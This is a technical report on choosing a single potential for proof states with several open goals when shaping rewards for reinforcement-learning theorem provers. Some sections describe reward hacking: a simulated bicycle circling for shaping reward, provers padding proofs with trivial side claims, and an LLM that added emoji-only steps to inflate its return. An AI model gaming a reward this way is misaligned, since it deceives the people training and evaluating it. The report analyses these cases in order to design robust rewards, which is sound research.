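# How to assign one potential to a proof state with several open goals

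## Proof states, open goals and potential-based reward shaping

An interactive theorem prover is a program that checks each step of a formal proof as a user builds it one command at a time. Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle are widely used examples. The user may be a mathematician or a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The network tries commands and receives a reward only when it completes a proof. A proof can take dozens of commands, and an attempt that fails on the last one receives no reward, just like an attempt that fails on the first.

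Designers therefore look for smaller rewards to give along the way, and the list of statements that still need a proof is an obvious place to find signs of progress. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025), for instance, tried a reward that compares the length of this list before and after each command. But extra rewards can teach the wrong behaviour. Potential-based reward shaping is the standard way to add them safely. The designer chooses a function Φ, called the potential, that assigns a number to every state, and adds the change in that number to the learner's reward at each step. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that this leaves the best behaviour unchanged.

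In theorem proving, one command can replace a goal with several new ones, all of which need a proof. A network can learn to estimate how promising a single goal is, but the potential Φ has to assign one number to the whole list. The designer could count the goals, or take the sum, product or minimum of the separate estimates.

All of these rules are allowed, because the theorem accepts any function Φ of the whole proof state as a potential, even the number of letters on the screen. The rules differ in how well they approximate V*, the best total reward that a prover can still obtain from a state. They also differ in what goes wrong when the reward is not exactly a change in potential, for example because the designer rewards finished statements but forgets to penalize new ones.

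### Goals and tactics in Lean

A goal is a statement that still needs a proof, together with the hypotheses available for proving it. Lean's reference manual defines the proof state as the ordered list of all goals open at a given moment. A tactic is a command that closes a goal, changes it, or replaces it with several goals, and it fails with an error if it can do none of these. Most tactics act only on the first goal in the list. In this report, a split is a tactic application that replaces one goal with two or more goals that must all be proved.

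The proof below, adapted from an example in Lean's manual, shows each of these events. It proves that 0 times any natural number is 0. Lean defines multiplication by recursion on the second factor, so `k * 0 = 0` holds by definition, but proving `0 * k = 0` requires induction.

```lean
theorem zero_times (k : Nat) : 0 * k = 0 := by
  induction k with
  | zero => rw [Nat.mul_zero]
  | succ j ih =>
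    rw [Nat.mul_succ]
    rw [Nat.add_zero]
    rw [ih]
```

The tactic `rw` rewrites a goal with a known equation, and closes the goal if both sides have become identical. Step by step, the proof state develops like this:

| Tactic | Goals open afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | `0 * k = 0` |
| `induction k` | `0 * 0 = 0` (base case); `0 * (j + 1) = 0`, with the hypothesis `ih : 0 * j = 0` (step case) |
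| `rw [Nat.mul_zero]` | `0 * (j + 1) = 0` |
| `rw [Nat.mul_succ]` | `0 * j + 0 = 0` |
| `rw [Nat.add_zero]` | `0 * j = 0` |
| `rw [ih]` | none |

The induction is the key step in this proof, and it is the only tactic that adds goals. Two of the rewrites bring the proof closer to its end without changing the number of goals. Larger splits are also common. *LeanTree* (Kripner, Šustr and Straka, 2025) gives the example of a theorem about a product n · m, where a single line splits both numbers into zero and nonzero cases and leaves four goals. Tactics in Rocq also split goals. For example, a tactic can replace the goal "A and B" with two goals, A and B.

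Kripner and colleagues describe open goals as holes in an unfinished proof term, the formal object that represents the proof. A tactic fills a hole with an expression, which may contain new holes. Once no holes remain, Lean passes the finished term to its kernel, which checks proofs independently of the tactics that built them. If the kernel accepts the term, the theorem as formally stated follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. According to Lean's guide to validating proofs, this check catches missing goals and unintentional bugs in tactics.

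An empty list of goals does not guarantee a correct proof. The LeanTree team's prover found 12 incorrect proofs on MiniF2F, a benchmark of competition and undergraduate problems, which an interaction tool for Lean accepted because it did not run the kernel on what the tactics produced. A reward for reaching an empty list would have rewarded all 12. The final reward should depend on whether the kernel accepts the proof.

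### Proving as a decision process

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a Markov decision process. At each step the learner chooses an action a in the current state s, and the environment moves it to a new state s' and gives a reward r. In a theorem prover the state is the proof state, the action is a tactic, and the transition is deterministic, since the same tactic applied to the same goals always gives the same result. *Direct Optimization of Generators for Search in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) models proving in Lean this way, with one end state for success, one for failure, and a reward of 0 or 1 given only at the end.

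The return is the total reward from a state to the end of the attempt,

r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + …

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less (with γ = 1 they all count equally). A policy is a rule for choosing actions. V*(s) denotes the highest expected return that any policy can achieve from s, and Q*(s, a) the expected return from taking action a in s and acting optimally afterwards. In each state the optimal policy picks an action with the highest Q*.

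The meaning of V* for a prover depends on the reward. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise. With γ = 1 and no time limit, V* is then 1 for every state that the available tactics can finish and 0 for every other state. With γ below 1, a state whose shortest proof needs n more tactics has V* = γ^(n−1), so states with shorter proofs have higher values. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover for Lean, instead receives a negative reward for each step. If the reward is −1 per tactic and γ = 1, a goal that needs n more tactics has V* = −n. The first scheme calls for an estimate of each goal's chance of success, and the second calls for an estimate of its number of remaining steps.

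Papers differ in how they define the state. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) takes the proof text written so far as the state, so a potential can depend on the history of the attempt as well as on the open goals. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) uses the list of open goals, but after a split its prover continues into each resulting branch independently. Kripner and Straka note that this departs from a simple Markov decision process. The theorem below covers the ordinary case, in which the prover is in one state at a time and the potential assigns one number to each state.

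### The shaping theorem

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, uses a bicycle that has to reach a goal a few steps away to show why extra rewards need care. Every ordinary step has a reward of −1, and arriving has a reward of 100. Suppose the designer adds 3 for each step towards the goal and changes nothing for steps away from it. One step forward and one step back then earn (−1 + 3) − 1 = +1 together, so with γ = 1 a rider who shuttles back and forth forever collects more than one who arrives. Randløv and Alstrøm reported in 1998 that their simulated bicycle, which was rewarded for driving towards the goal but not penalised for driving away, went round in circles of 20 to 50 metres near its starting point.

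The repair is to charge 3 for each step back. The round trip then costs 2, exactly as it did before the designer interfered. Potential-based shaping does this in general. For any function Φ of the state, the shaping reward is

F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

and the learner receives r + F in place of r. The theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell states that every policy that is optimal with the reward r + F is also optimal with r alone, and vice versa.

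The proof takes a few lines. Optimal action values satisfy the Bellman equation, which breaks a return into the next reward and the best that can follow it:

Q*(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q*(s', a') ]

Here E is the average over possible next states (in Lean there is only one) and the maximum runs over the next actions a'. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides. Then add γΦ(s') outside the maximum and subtract it again inside:

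Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s', a') − Φ(s')) ]

This is the Bellman equation of the shaped problem, with Q* − Φ as its solution. Shaping lowers the value of every action in s by the same amount, Φ(s), and so the best action stays the best. (When γ = 1 the theorem also needs the process to be sure of reaching an end state.)

The argument holds for any function Φ of the state, provided the learner receives both terms of F at every step. According to *Reward Shaping*, the 1999 paper also proved a partial converse: under an assumption about the transitions, potential-based shaping is the only additive change to the reward that preserves the optimal policies. Jenner and colleagues obtained a similar result in 2022 from weaker assumptions. A different kind of bonus may still be harmless in a particular prover, but its designer has to show that separately.

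### What the shaping rewards add up to

Consider an attempt that passes through the states s_0, s_1, …, s_T. The shaping rewards contribute to its return the sum, over t from 0 to T − 1, of

γ^t [ γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t) ]

Collect the positive and the negative terms separately:

[ γΦ(s_1) + γ²Φ(s_2) + … + γ^T Φ(s_T) ] − [ Φ(s_0) + γΦ(s_1) + … + γ^(T−1) Φ(s_{T−1}) ]

Every term from γΦ(s_1) up to γ^(T−1) Φ(s_{T−1}) occurs once in each bracket and cancels. What remains is

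γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

Grześ (2017) derives this sum in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* and concludes that every end state needs potential 0, because the prover's choices determine s_T but cannot influence Φ(s_0).

The shaping rewards of a whole attempt then add up to −Φ(s_0), whichever tactics the prover chose. We can test this on the induction proof above, with γ = 1 and potentials of 3, −1, 7, 2, 5 and 0 for its six states, all picked at random except the last. The five tactics receive −4, +8, −5, +3 and −5, a total of −3. These rewards are useless as guidance and penalize the induction, so a learner might need much longer to find the proof. But they cannot make a worse proof score higher than a better one, because the shaping rewards on any other route from the same theorem to an end state would also total −3.

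Shaping changes when reward arrives, but not the total. If closing a goal raises the potential, the prover loses the same amount of reward elsewhere, either at a split or at the end.

### Why V* is the ideal potential

If every potential is safe, a designer can choose purely for learning speed, and here V* is the natural target. Shaping turns the optimal value of each state into V*(s) − Φ(s). With Φ = V* this is 0 everywhere, and the shaped reward for an action becomes, in a deterministic environment,

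r + γV*(s') − V*(s) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that this shaped reward is 0 for an optimal action and negative for any other. The learner can therefore recognize a mistaken tactic from its immediate reward, without waiting for the end of the proof.

V* is unknown in practice, so Φ is an estimate with error e(s) = Φ(s) − V*(s). The shaped reward is then the reward that Φ = V* would give, plus γe(s') − e(s). With γ = 1, an error that is the same before and after a tactic cancels, and only a change in the error misleads the learner. This matters for splits because an estimate that is accurate for single goals can still produce a large jump in error when one goal becomes three, if the rule for combining the three values is poor.

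Even a perfect potential does not guarantee fast learning. Müller and Kudenko used the exact V* as the potential in a 25-by-25 grid world and varied only the learner's initial action values. Starting from −1 or 1, the learner had not converged after 100,000 training steps. Starting from 0, it converged fast but took much longer to become stable, and starting from 0.01 removed that delay. If two potentials give different results in a real prover, the difference can therefore come from something other than the potentials.

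The 1999 experiments included a grid world with subgoals, which Klassen also describes. The agent had to collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a final square. The potential was −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5, where n is the number of subgoals already achieved and t is the estimated number of steps for the whole task. Counting subgoals in this way gives a rough estimate of V* when each step has a reward of −1. The number of flags is fixed, whereas a tactic can create new goals.

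The usual candidate for a prover's potential is its chance of success. Kim and Yun interpret their tactic-level rewards as a discrete approximation of shaping, where the potential is the probability that the proof so far can be completed, and 0 for the error state. With a success reward and γ = 1, the true V* of a proof state is either 0 or 1. A value such as 0.4 can express uncertainty about which of the two it is, or it can be the success rate of the current prover, which is far from optimal and fails on many goals that have proofs. The current prover's success rate is a useful potential because the identity behind the theorem holds for any policy. If Φ is the current prover's expected return, the shaped reward measures how much better or worse a tactic leaves that prover than its average choice would have.

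### The running example

A small example lets us compare the rules. A prover applies a tactic that splits a single goal into three, A, B and C, then closes them in that order. Each goal has a provability estimate p, the estimated chance that the prover can prove it, and an estimated number of steps remaining, counted in tactics. The original goal's estimate of 11 steps includes the split.

| Goal | Provability estimate p | Steps remaining |
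|---|---|---|
| Original goal | 0.4 | 11 |
| A | 0.9 | 1 |
| B | 0.8 | 2 |
| C | 0.5 | 7 |

A is nearly trivial, B is easy, and C has most of the difficulty, as the step case of an induction usually does. The three goals share no undetermined term, so proving one doesn't change the others.

The proof state changes from the original goal to the list A, B, C, then to B, C, then to C alone, and finally to the empty list. Closing B and C takes several tactics each, so there are also intermediate states in which a goal has changed but is not yet closed. With γ = 1, the example can skip these states because the shaping rewards telescope. The rewards for the seven tactics spent on C add up to the potential after the last tactic minus the potential before the first, regardless of the potentials in between.

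## Rewards for closing goals and for reducing their number

The simplest potential for a proof state charges a fixed amount for every open goal. Let n(s) be the number of goals open in state s, and let c be a positive constant. Then

Φ(s) = −c · n(s)

The empty list has potential 0, as an end state should. (An attempt that runs out of time with goals still open also has to end at potential 0, which takes more care.)

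With γ = 1, the reward for a tactic that takes the list from n goals to n' goals is c(n − n'). The reward is therefore c for closing a goal and zero for a rewrite that leaves the number of goals unchanged. A split removes one goal and adds k, so its reward is −c(k − 1). Every complete proof starts with one goal and ends with none, so its rewards sum to c however many splits it contains.

The table below applies this to the running example with c = 1. The last column shows closure credit, a fixed reward for each closed goal with no penalty for new ones.

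| Step | Goals open afterwards | Reward from the count potential | Closure credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split into A, B and C | 3 | −2 | 0 |
| Close A | 2 | +1 | +1 |
| Close B | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Close C | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Total | | +1 | +3 |

With the count potential, a prover's total reward also doesn't depend on whether it combines several tactics into one step. In Lean, `constructor <;> simp` splits a goal "P and Q" in two and runs the simplifier on both parts. If the simplifier closes both, the list goes from one goal to none and the prover earns c, the same total as if it had run the three tactics separately.

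The count potential is a crude estimate of V*. Suppose each tactic has a reward of −1. The split in the running example is a useful step, so it raises V* from −11 to −10, but it lowers the potential from −1 to −3. Later, when only C is left, the potential is back at its starting value of −1, even though the prover has made progress. The first six of the seven tactics used on C get no reward from the potential.

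Changes in the number of open goals carry some information. In *Rethinking Supervision Granularity*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cut existing Lean proofs into segments wherever this number changed, and trained models to write one segment at a time. Depending on the training data, these models proved between 60.90% and 66.31% of the problems in MiniF2F, consistently more than models trained on single tactics or on whole proofs. But the method treats increases and decreases alike, so its success is not evidence that fewer open goals are better. Xu and colleagues also note that some changes in the meaning of a proof state don't change the number of open goals.

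### Why closure credit rewards extra goals

Suppose a finished proof contains splits into k_1, k_2, … goals and m closures. The number of open goals starts at 1. Each split adds k_i − 1 to it, each closure subtracts 1, and at the end it is 0:

1 + Σ(k_i − 1) − m = 0

So m = 1 + Σ(k_i − 1). With closure credit, the prover receives c · m on top of the final reward, and this amount grows with every goal the prover creates.

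A prover in Lean can create new goals at any point. The tactic `have` states a side claim and replaces the current goal with two: the claim, and the original goal with the claim as an extra hypothesis. Suppose one tactic can prove a theorem, the final reward is 1, and each closed goal adds c = 0.1. The direct proof closes one goal and earns 1 + 0.1 = 1.1. A prover that first states and proves ten trivial claims, such as 1 + 1 = 2, closes eleven goals and earns 1 + 1.1 = 2.1 for a worse proof of the same theorem.

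Discounting doesn't solve this. With γ = 0.99, the padded proof's 20 extra tactics reduce the value of the final reward, but the proof still earns about 1.81, compared with 1.1 for the unpadded one. Without a limit on the number of steps, a prover that states and proves trivial claims forever earns about 4.97, just as the bicycle rider earns reward by riding back and forth without ever arriving.

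A penalty for creating goals fixes this. Each `have` turns one goal into two, so its penalty should be c(2 − 1) = 0.1. Ten of them subtract 1.0, and the padded proof gets a total reward of 1.1, the same as the direct one. The result is the count potential again. A split into k goals should be penalized for only k − 1 of them, because it also removes the goal it replaces. Penalizing all k would subtract 0.2 for each `have` and leave the padded proof with 0.1. The prover would then learn to avoid splits, including the useful ones.

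If the state includes the history of the attempt, the number of goals closed so far can serve as a potential, Φ = c × (closures so far). With γ = 1, its shaping reward is c per closure, exactly like closure credit, until the last step. There the potential has to drop to 0, which produces a negative reward that cancels everything the prover has collected. Closure credit leaves this out. Adding it would make the reward safe, but the penalty would arrive just as the prover finishes the proof, and the prover might at first learn to avoid finishing. A penalty at each split gives the same protection earlier.

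Failing to subtract the final potential at the end of an attempt does little harm when someone fixes the list of subgoals in advance. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a potential that grows by a constant with each subgoal achieved. If every successful attempt must achieve the same subgoals, the final potential is the same for all of them and cannot change their order. A student project, Sena's *Granularity in Reward Shaping for Automated Theorem Proving Without Prior Knowledge* (2025), is a small example. In a simulation of Lean with two theorems and 18 tactics, it gave an agent +10 for a finished proof, +2 for each correct step and −0.1 for each incorrect one. The agent could not gain reward by adding unnecessary steps, because a step was correct only if it followed a proof Sena had written beforehand. A prover that looks for unknown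 proofs has no predetermined list of subgoals or correct steps.

### Similar rewards in existing systems

Researchers have observed this kind of padding in models that solve mathematical problems in ordinary language. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024), Gao, Xu and colleagues used a second model to score each step of a solution and added the scores to the reward for a correct answer. Useless steps also received positive scores, so the trained model wrote more and more steps, some of them a single word or an emoji. One solution had a return of 146.42. The model was less accurate than one rewarded only for correct answers. Gao and colleagues propose two repairs. One of them, Delta, uses the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps as the reward, so the sum telescopes and stays bounded however many steps the model adds. The survey *Enhancing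 Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites several other studies in which models added correct but unnecessary steps.

For formal proofs the evidence is thinner. The reward that *Leanabell-Prover-V2* tested for a tactic is

max(0, 1 − goals after / goals before)

Taking the maximum with 0 means that splits are not penalized. In the running example the split earns 0, and closing A, B and C earns 1/3, 1/2 and 1. The paper does not specify how to combine these values. Their sum is 1.83, while a proof that closes its only goal directly earns 1, so summing would reward opening extra goals. Averaging them over the 11 tactics gives 0.17 and would favour short proofs instead. In either case only successful proofs receive the bonus, so a prover gains nothing by closing goals in an attempt that fails.

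The model proved 67.2% of the MiniF2F test problems with this bonus and 68.4% with only the reward for success or failure. The difference is about three problems out of 244 and may be noise, but the bonus did not help much. A reward based on the number of tactics in the proof did slightly better, at 69.2%.

*Bourbaki* (Zimmer, Ji and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to closure credit. Its prover states its own side claims with `have`, and its objective adds λ times the reward for solving such a claim to the reward for the theorem itself. Stating a claim carries no penalty, and the theorem may not need it. However, *Bourbaki* uses the number of solved claims, together with proof depth, to guide a tree search and not to train the model. Trivial claims can therefore waste part of the search budget, but the model does not learn to produce more of them. With DeepSeek-Prover-V2 as the underlying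 model and 128 samples, the search solved 23 of the 658 university competition problems in PutnamBench, while plain sampling solved 15. The experiment did not test the bonus for side claims separately, so the bonus may have contributed much of this gain or none of it.

*IneqAgent* (2026), a system that proves inequalities in Lean, also scores its search candidates partly by structure, with a bonus for new lines that begin with `have`, `suffices` or `lemma`. It clips the total of these structural terms to between 0 and 0.95. A cap like this limits how much a candidate can gain from unnecessary lines, though they can still raise its score.

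### The discount factor and idle steps

So far γ was mostly 1. With γ below 1, a designer might still pay the plain difference in the count, c(n − n'), for each tactic. The correct shaping reward is

F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s) = cn − γcn'

Subtracting F from the plain difference leaves −cn' + γcn', which means

plain difference = F − (1 − γ)c · n'

The second term is a penalty, applied at each step, for every goal that is open after the step. With c = 1 and γ = 0.99, the penalty for three open goals is 0.03 per tactic. F cannot change which proof is best, so this penalty is the only part of the plain difference that can.

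The standing charge makes the order of the goals matter. In the running example, closing A, B and C in that order incurs about 0.14 in standing charges over 11 tactics. Starting with C incurs about 0.25, because A and B stay open during the seven tactics that C takes. Both orders use the same tactics and give the same proof. The plain difference favours closing the easy goals first, but a prover with limited time may do better to start with C, because if it cannot prove C, the work on A and B is wasted. A split also adds less to the total charge the later it comes.

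The correct form gives the prover a small reward even for doing nothing useful. If a tactic leaves three goals open, as before, F is 3c − 3γc, which is +0.03 with the same numbers. Müller and Kudenko show that this happens with all negative potentials, and that even a slightly harmful step can earn a positive reward. Harmful steps rarely earn one when the potential is based on a goal count, because the count cannot change by less than one goal. With γ = 0.99, a split into two goals earns a positive reward only if more than 99 goals are already open.

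The reward for idling exactly offsets the discount on a delayed reward for closing a goal. Suppose one goal is open, with c = 1. A prover that closes it at once receives F = 1. A prover that idles for one step first receives 0.01 now and 1 at the next step, which is discounted to 0.99, so the total is still 1. After j idle steps, the two parts are 1 − γ^j and γ^j, which also add up to 1. Idling therefore doesn't change the total shaping reward, but each step of delay still shrinks the final reward for the proof, as it did without the potential.

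This cancellation works only once the learner's value estimates account for the later rewards. Before then, early in training, the learner may choose an idle step with a reward of 0.03 over a split with a reward of about −2. The plain difference gives 0 for idling, which removes this particular incentive, but it permanently changes the problem.

### TacticZero's intermediate rewards

*TacticZero* (Wu, Walder and colleagues, 2021) trained a prover for HOL4, another interactive theorem prover, entirely by reinforcement learning. The prover received a reward of 5 for a proof, or 15 if the theorem had been difficult in earlier attempts, and −5 for a failure after 50 steps. For intermediate steps, it received +0.1 when a tactic produced new subgoals, +0.2 when a tactic solved a subgoal, and −0.1 otherwise. The discount factor was 0.99.

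We can test whether any potential produces these rewards. A tactic that fails leaves the state unchanged and earns −0.1. For a shaping reward this would require

0.99 · Φ(s) − Φ(s) = −0.1

and therefore Φ(s) = 10. A tactic can fail in any state, so every state before the end would need the potential 10. But then every step between two such states would earn −0.1, including a step that produces new subgoals, which in TacticZero earns +0.1. No potential fits.

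Even if we treat the −0.1 as an ordinary penalty per step, TacticZero's remaining bonuses, 0.2 for new subgoals and 0.3 for a solved one, still aren't potential-based shaping. Shaping rewards telescope, so the discounted bonuses would have to add up to the same total for any two proofs of the same theorem. In TacticZero, the total can be larger for a proof with more subgoals.

An example from Wu and colleagues' paper shows that a longer proof can have a higher return when the final reward is small. To prove that "p and q" implies "p and q", the prover splits the statement into two subgoals, and the simplifier closes each of them. An unnecessary induction on p would replace one of these subgoals with two new ones. If the simplifier closes those as well, the proof takes five tactics instead of three. With a final reward of 5, the short proof has a return of about 5.39 and the longer one about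 5.58. With a final reward of 15, the short proof has the higher return, but only by about 0.005.

Wu and colleagues write that the penalty for failure reduces the tendency to collect rewards through "irrelevant progress" by widening the gap between success and failure. The penalty cannot help in the example above, where both attempts succeed. The choice of tactics probably protected better against this. The prover had only nine tactics, none of which lets it state an arbitrary side claim, and repeating a tactic on the same goal eventually changes nothing and incurs a penalty of 0.1.

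TacticZero did well for its time, proving 132 of 268 test theorems, while three established automatic provers using learned premise selection proved 112 between them. Wu and colleagues tested different search strategies but not different rewards, so we can't tell from their experiments whether the intermediate rewards helped or whether the prover learned to take detours.

### Comparing tactics after a single step

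Rajaee, Pratik and colleagues (2025), in *Local Look-Ahead Guidance via Verifier-in-the-Loop for Automated Theorem Proving*, use the number of open goals in a different way. Their prover, LeanListener, never adds up rewards along a proof. It compares several tactics in the same state by what each one does immediately. A valid tactic receives

softplus(n − n'), where softplus(x) = (1/β) ln(1 + e^(βx)) and β = 0.5

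and an invalid tactic receives 0. The softplus function turns any number into a positive one and preserves the order:

| Effect of the tactic | Reward |
|---|---|
| Closes one goal | 1.95 |
| Leaves the number unchanged | 1.39 |
| Splits one goal into two | 0.95 |
| Splits one goal into three | 0.63 |
| Invalid | 0 |

Rajaee and colleagues started training from ReProver, an existing model that suggests the next tactic from the proof state and relevant library theorems. The training states came from human proofs in the LeanDojo benchmark. For each state, the model proposed eight tactics, and the researchers added the human's tactic as a ninth if it was missing. Lean then ran each tactic. The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), subtracts the group's average reward from each tactic's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Training then makes tactics with above-average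 rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. It took 10,000 steps and about 40 days of computing time on an A100 GPU, and every 50 steps the newly trained model replaced the one proposing tactics.

Suppose the reward were exactly the potential difference Φ(s') − Φ(s). All tactics in a group start from the same s, so subtracting the average removes Φ(s), and the comparison depends only on how many goals are open after each tactic. Goals that the prover closes later do not affect it. In the running example, the split would receive its −2 but none of the three +1 rewards that follow. The potential differences do not telescope, and the shaping theorem does not apply because it concerns the return of a whole attempt.

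Whether training discourages a useful split depends on the other tactics in its group. Suppose that one of eight tactics splits the goal into three, four leave the number of goals unchanged, and three are invalid. The average reward is 0.77, so training makes the split less likely, even if it is the induction that the proof needs and the other four valid tactics make no progress. If only two of the other tactics are valid and five are invalid, the average is 0.42 and training makes the split more likely. About 41% of ReProver's proposals were valid at the start, or roughly three in eight, so many splits probably earned above-average rewards at first. As the model learns to avoid invalid tactics, the average rises and splits are more likely to fall below it. GRPO also penalizes large departures from the original model, which limits this effect.

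The measured effects of the training were mostly on validity:

| Measure | ReProver | LeanListener |
|---|---|---|
| Valid tactics among the top eight | 40.77% | 51.01% |
| States without any valid tactic | 12.74% | 7.44% |
| Theorems proved, random test set | 52.76% | 53.21% |
| Theorems proved, test set with new premises | 40.86% | 41.11% |

LeanListener also needed up to 20% less time to prove the same number of theorems, and its proofs were generally shorter. But a gain of ten percentage points in valid tactics raised the share of theorems proved by less than half a percentage point.

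Rajaee and colleagues compared this with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of a valid and an invalid tactic and ignores the number of goals. With pairs from the current model, DPO reached 50.25% to 50.90%, less than ReProver without further training. With pairs produced in advance by the original model, it reached only 31.27% to 35.99%. They credit GRPO's advantage partly to the more informative reward, but the comparison changes both the training method and the reward. The paper does not include a run of GRPO with a reward for validity alone, which would separate the two effects.

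One result fits the concern about splits. Among theorems that ReProver proves, LeanListener fails on only one that ReProver proves in a single step, but on more that take it several steps. Rajaee and colleagues attribute this to training that looks only one step ahead, and suggest looking further. But longer proofs offer more chances to fail anyway, and the paper does not report results separately for proofs with splits.

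With more steps of look-ahead, the rewards for later closures would count. A better potential would also help, even with a single step. In the running example, if the potential is minus the number of remaining tactics, the split raises it from −11 to −10, while a rewrite that makes no progress leaves it at −11. The split would then score higher than the rewrite, whereas it scores lower when the reward depends on the number of goals.

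## Adding up per-goal estimates

If the potential of a single goal is minus the number of tactics it still needs, the obvious way to handle several goals is to add up their potentials. This sum rewards every useful tactic, including those that split a goal. A designer whose network estimates provability might add up those estimates instead, but that sum rewards splits far too much and penalizes the prover for closing goals.

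### Remaining steps

Let d(g) be the number of tactics in the shortest proof of goal g, and let

Φ(s) = −Σ d(g)

where the sum runs over all goals open in s. Suppose that each tactic has a reward of −1, that γ = 1, and that each tactic acts on one goal and leaves the others unchanged. A proof of the whole list then consists of a separate proof for each goal, and its length is the sum of their lengths. The prover reaches the shortest total by finding the shortest proof of every goal, in any order. So V*(s) is exactly −Σ d(g).

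In the running example the steps remaining go from 11 to 1 + 2 + 7 = 10 at the split, and then to 9, 7 and 0:

| Step | Potential afterwards | Shaping reward | Cost of the tactics | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split into A, B and C | −10 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Close A | −9 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Close B | −7 | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| Close C | 0 | +7 | −7 | 0 |

The split earns +1, like any other tactic that brings the proof one step closer to its end. Stating the trivial claim 1 + 1 = 2 adds a goal that needs one tactic, so the prover loses 1 in potential and 1 for the tactic itself. Closing the claim afterwards earns 0, so the whole penalty for the detour comes when the prover states the claim.

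With γ below 1 the formula needs a correction. Gehring, Asai and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Classical Planning*, point out that the value of a state n steps from the end is then not −n but

V* = −(1 − γ^n) / (1 − γ)

because later steps cost less. For the ten steps after the split and γ = 0.99, this is −9.56. The designer has to add up the steps first and discount the total. Discounting A, B and C separately and then adding gives −9.78, because it treats all three proofs as if they started at once. The correction also keeps the potential finite. A goal without a proof has infinite d, but its potential is only −1/(1 − γ) = −100, which is what a prover would pay if it applied tactics forever.

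### Errors in the estimates

In practice a network has to estimate d(g), and some errors grow with the number of goals. Suppose it overestimates every goal by b steps. If n goals are open, the potential is

−Σ (d(g) + b) = −Σ d(g) − b · n

which is the correct potential plus a count potential with c = b. A split into three then costs an extra 2b. If the network underestimates every goal by b, the sign flips and splits earn too much. With estimates that are one step too low, the potential in the running example goes from −10 to −7 at the split, so the split earns +3 instead of +1. A network that doubles every estimate does less harm, since it only doubles all the shaping rewards.

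A network can avoid the addition by reading the whole list of goals and estimating the total directly. George, Huang and colleagues trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters to do this in *LeanProgress* (2025). They ran ReProver on theorems from two Lean collections, kept the shortest proof it found for each, and labelled every state with the number of tactics left. Most of these proofs were one or two tactics long, so they discarded most of the short ones to raise the share of long proofs in the training data.

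| Input to the model | Exactly right | Mean error in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Open goals only | 62.5% | 5.08 |
| Open goals and previous tactics | 75.8% | 3.15 |

A mean error of three steps is large compared with the +1 that a good tactic should earn, although errors shared by neighbouring states cancel out. George and colleagues measured only the error in individual states, so we don't know how much noise would remain in the rewards.

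George and colleagues used the predictions to guide a search. Combined with ReProver's tactic probabilities at a weight of 0.2, the predictions raised the share of test theorems proved from 41.4% to 45.2%. Used alone, they lowered it to 18.5%. This drop may be partly because the labels came only from successful proofs, so the model was never trained on a state that leads nowhere. George and colleagues suggest using the predictions as a reward for reinforcement learning, but have not tried it.

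### Sums and maxima in classical planning

Researchers in classical planning faced the same choice of rule more than twenty years ago. A planner looks for a sequence of actions that makes several facts true at once, for example that every package is at its destination. Each action has preconditions, and it makes some facts true and others false. Bonet and Geffner (2001), in *Planning as heuristic search*, estimate the cost of each fact separately. A fact that is already true costs 0. Any other fact costs 1 plus the cost of the preconditions of the cheapest action that produces it. For a set of facts, they compare two rules:

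- The additive heuristic takes the sum of the costs. It can be too high, because one action may help with several facts.
- The max heuristic takes the largest cost. It can never exceed the true cost, but it ignores all facts except the most expensive one.

They tested both rules in a planner that works backwards from the goal. Each of its states is a set of subgoals still to achieve, much like a proof state. The max heuristic was "almost useless" and solved very few problems in two domains with mostly independent subgoals, delivering packages and carrying balls between rooms. It did slightly better than the sum in the Tower of Hanoi and a domain about changing tires, where subgoals interact more. Both rules solved roughly the same problems in the remaining two domains, stacking blocks and sliding-tile puzzles, but the max heuristic took longer.

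This favours the sum for theorem proving, at least while the goals are independent. The main reason that it overestimates in planning is also weaker in Lean, where most tactics act on a single goal and so cannot contribute to two at once. (A lemma that several goals need is an exception.)

Gehring and colleagues went on to use such heuristics as potentials for reinforcement learning. Each action had a reward of −1, and the potential was minus the estimated number of steps, with the discount correction above. They trained agents on small problems in eight planning domains, 20 times per setting, with the additive heuristic, with a related heuristic called FF, and without shaping. FF counts an action only once even if several subgoals need it. After training, the learned values guided a search on larger problems, limited to 100,000 state evaluations. The table shows averages for three of the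 domains, each with 250 test problems:

| | Blocks | Ferry | Logistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals reached in training, no shaping | 362 | 516 | 93 |
| Goals reached in training, additive heuristic | 527 | 976 | 502 |
| Test problems solved, no shaping | 73 | 40 | 0 |
| Test problems solved, additive heuristic with training | 187 | 234 | 54 |
| Test problems solved, additive heuristic without training | 126 | 138 | 106 |

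With the additive potential, agents reached the goal more often during training in seven of the eight domains. FF helped in all eight, but the additive potential did about as well in most of them, so counting shared actions twice did little harm. The test results are harder to interpret because the search added the heuristic back to the learned values, so shaped agents also had its help during the test. In Logistics, training made the heuristic worse. These are the most direct experiments on using sums of subgoal costs as potentials, and they show faster progress in training, but they did not involve a theorem prover.

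### Costs in a proof search

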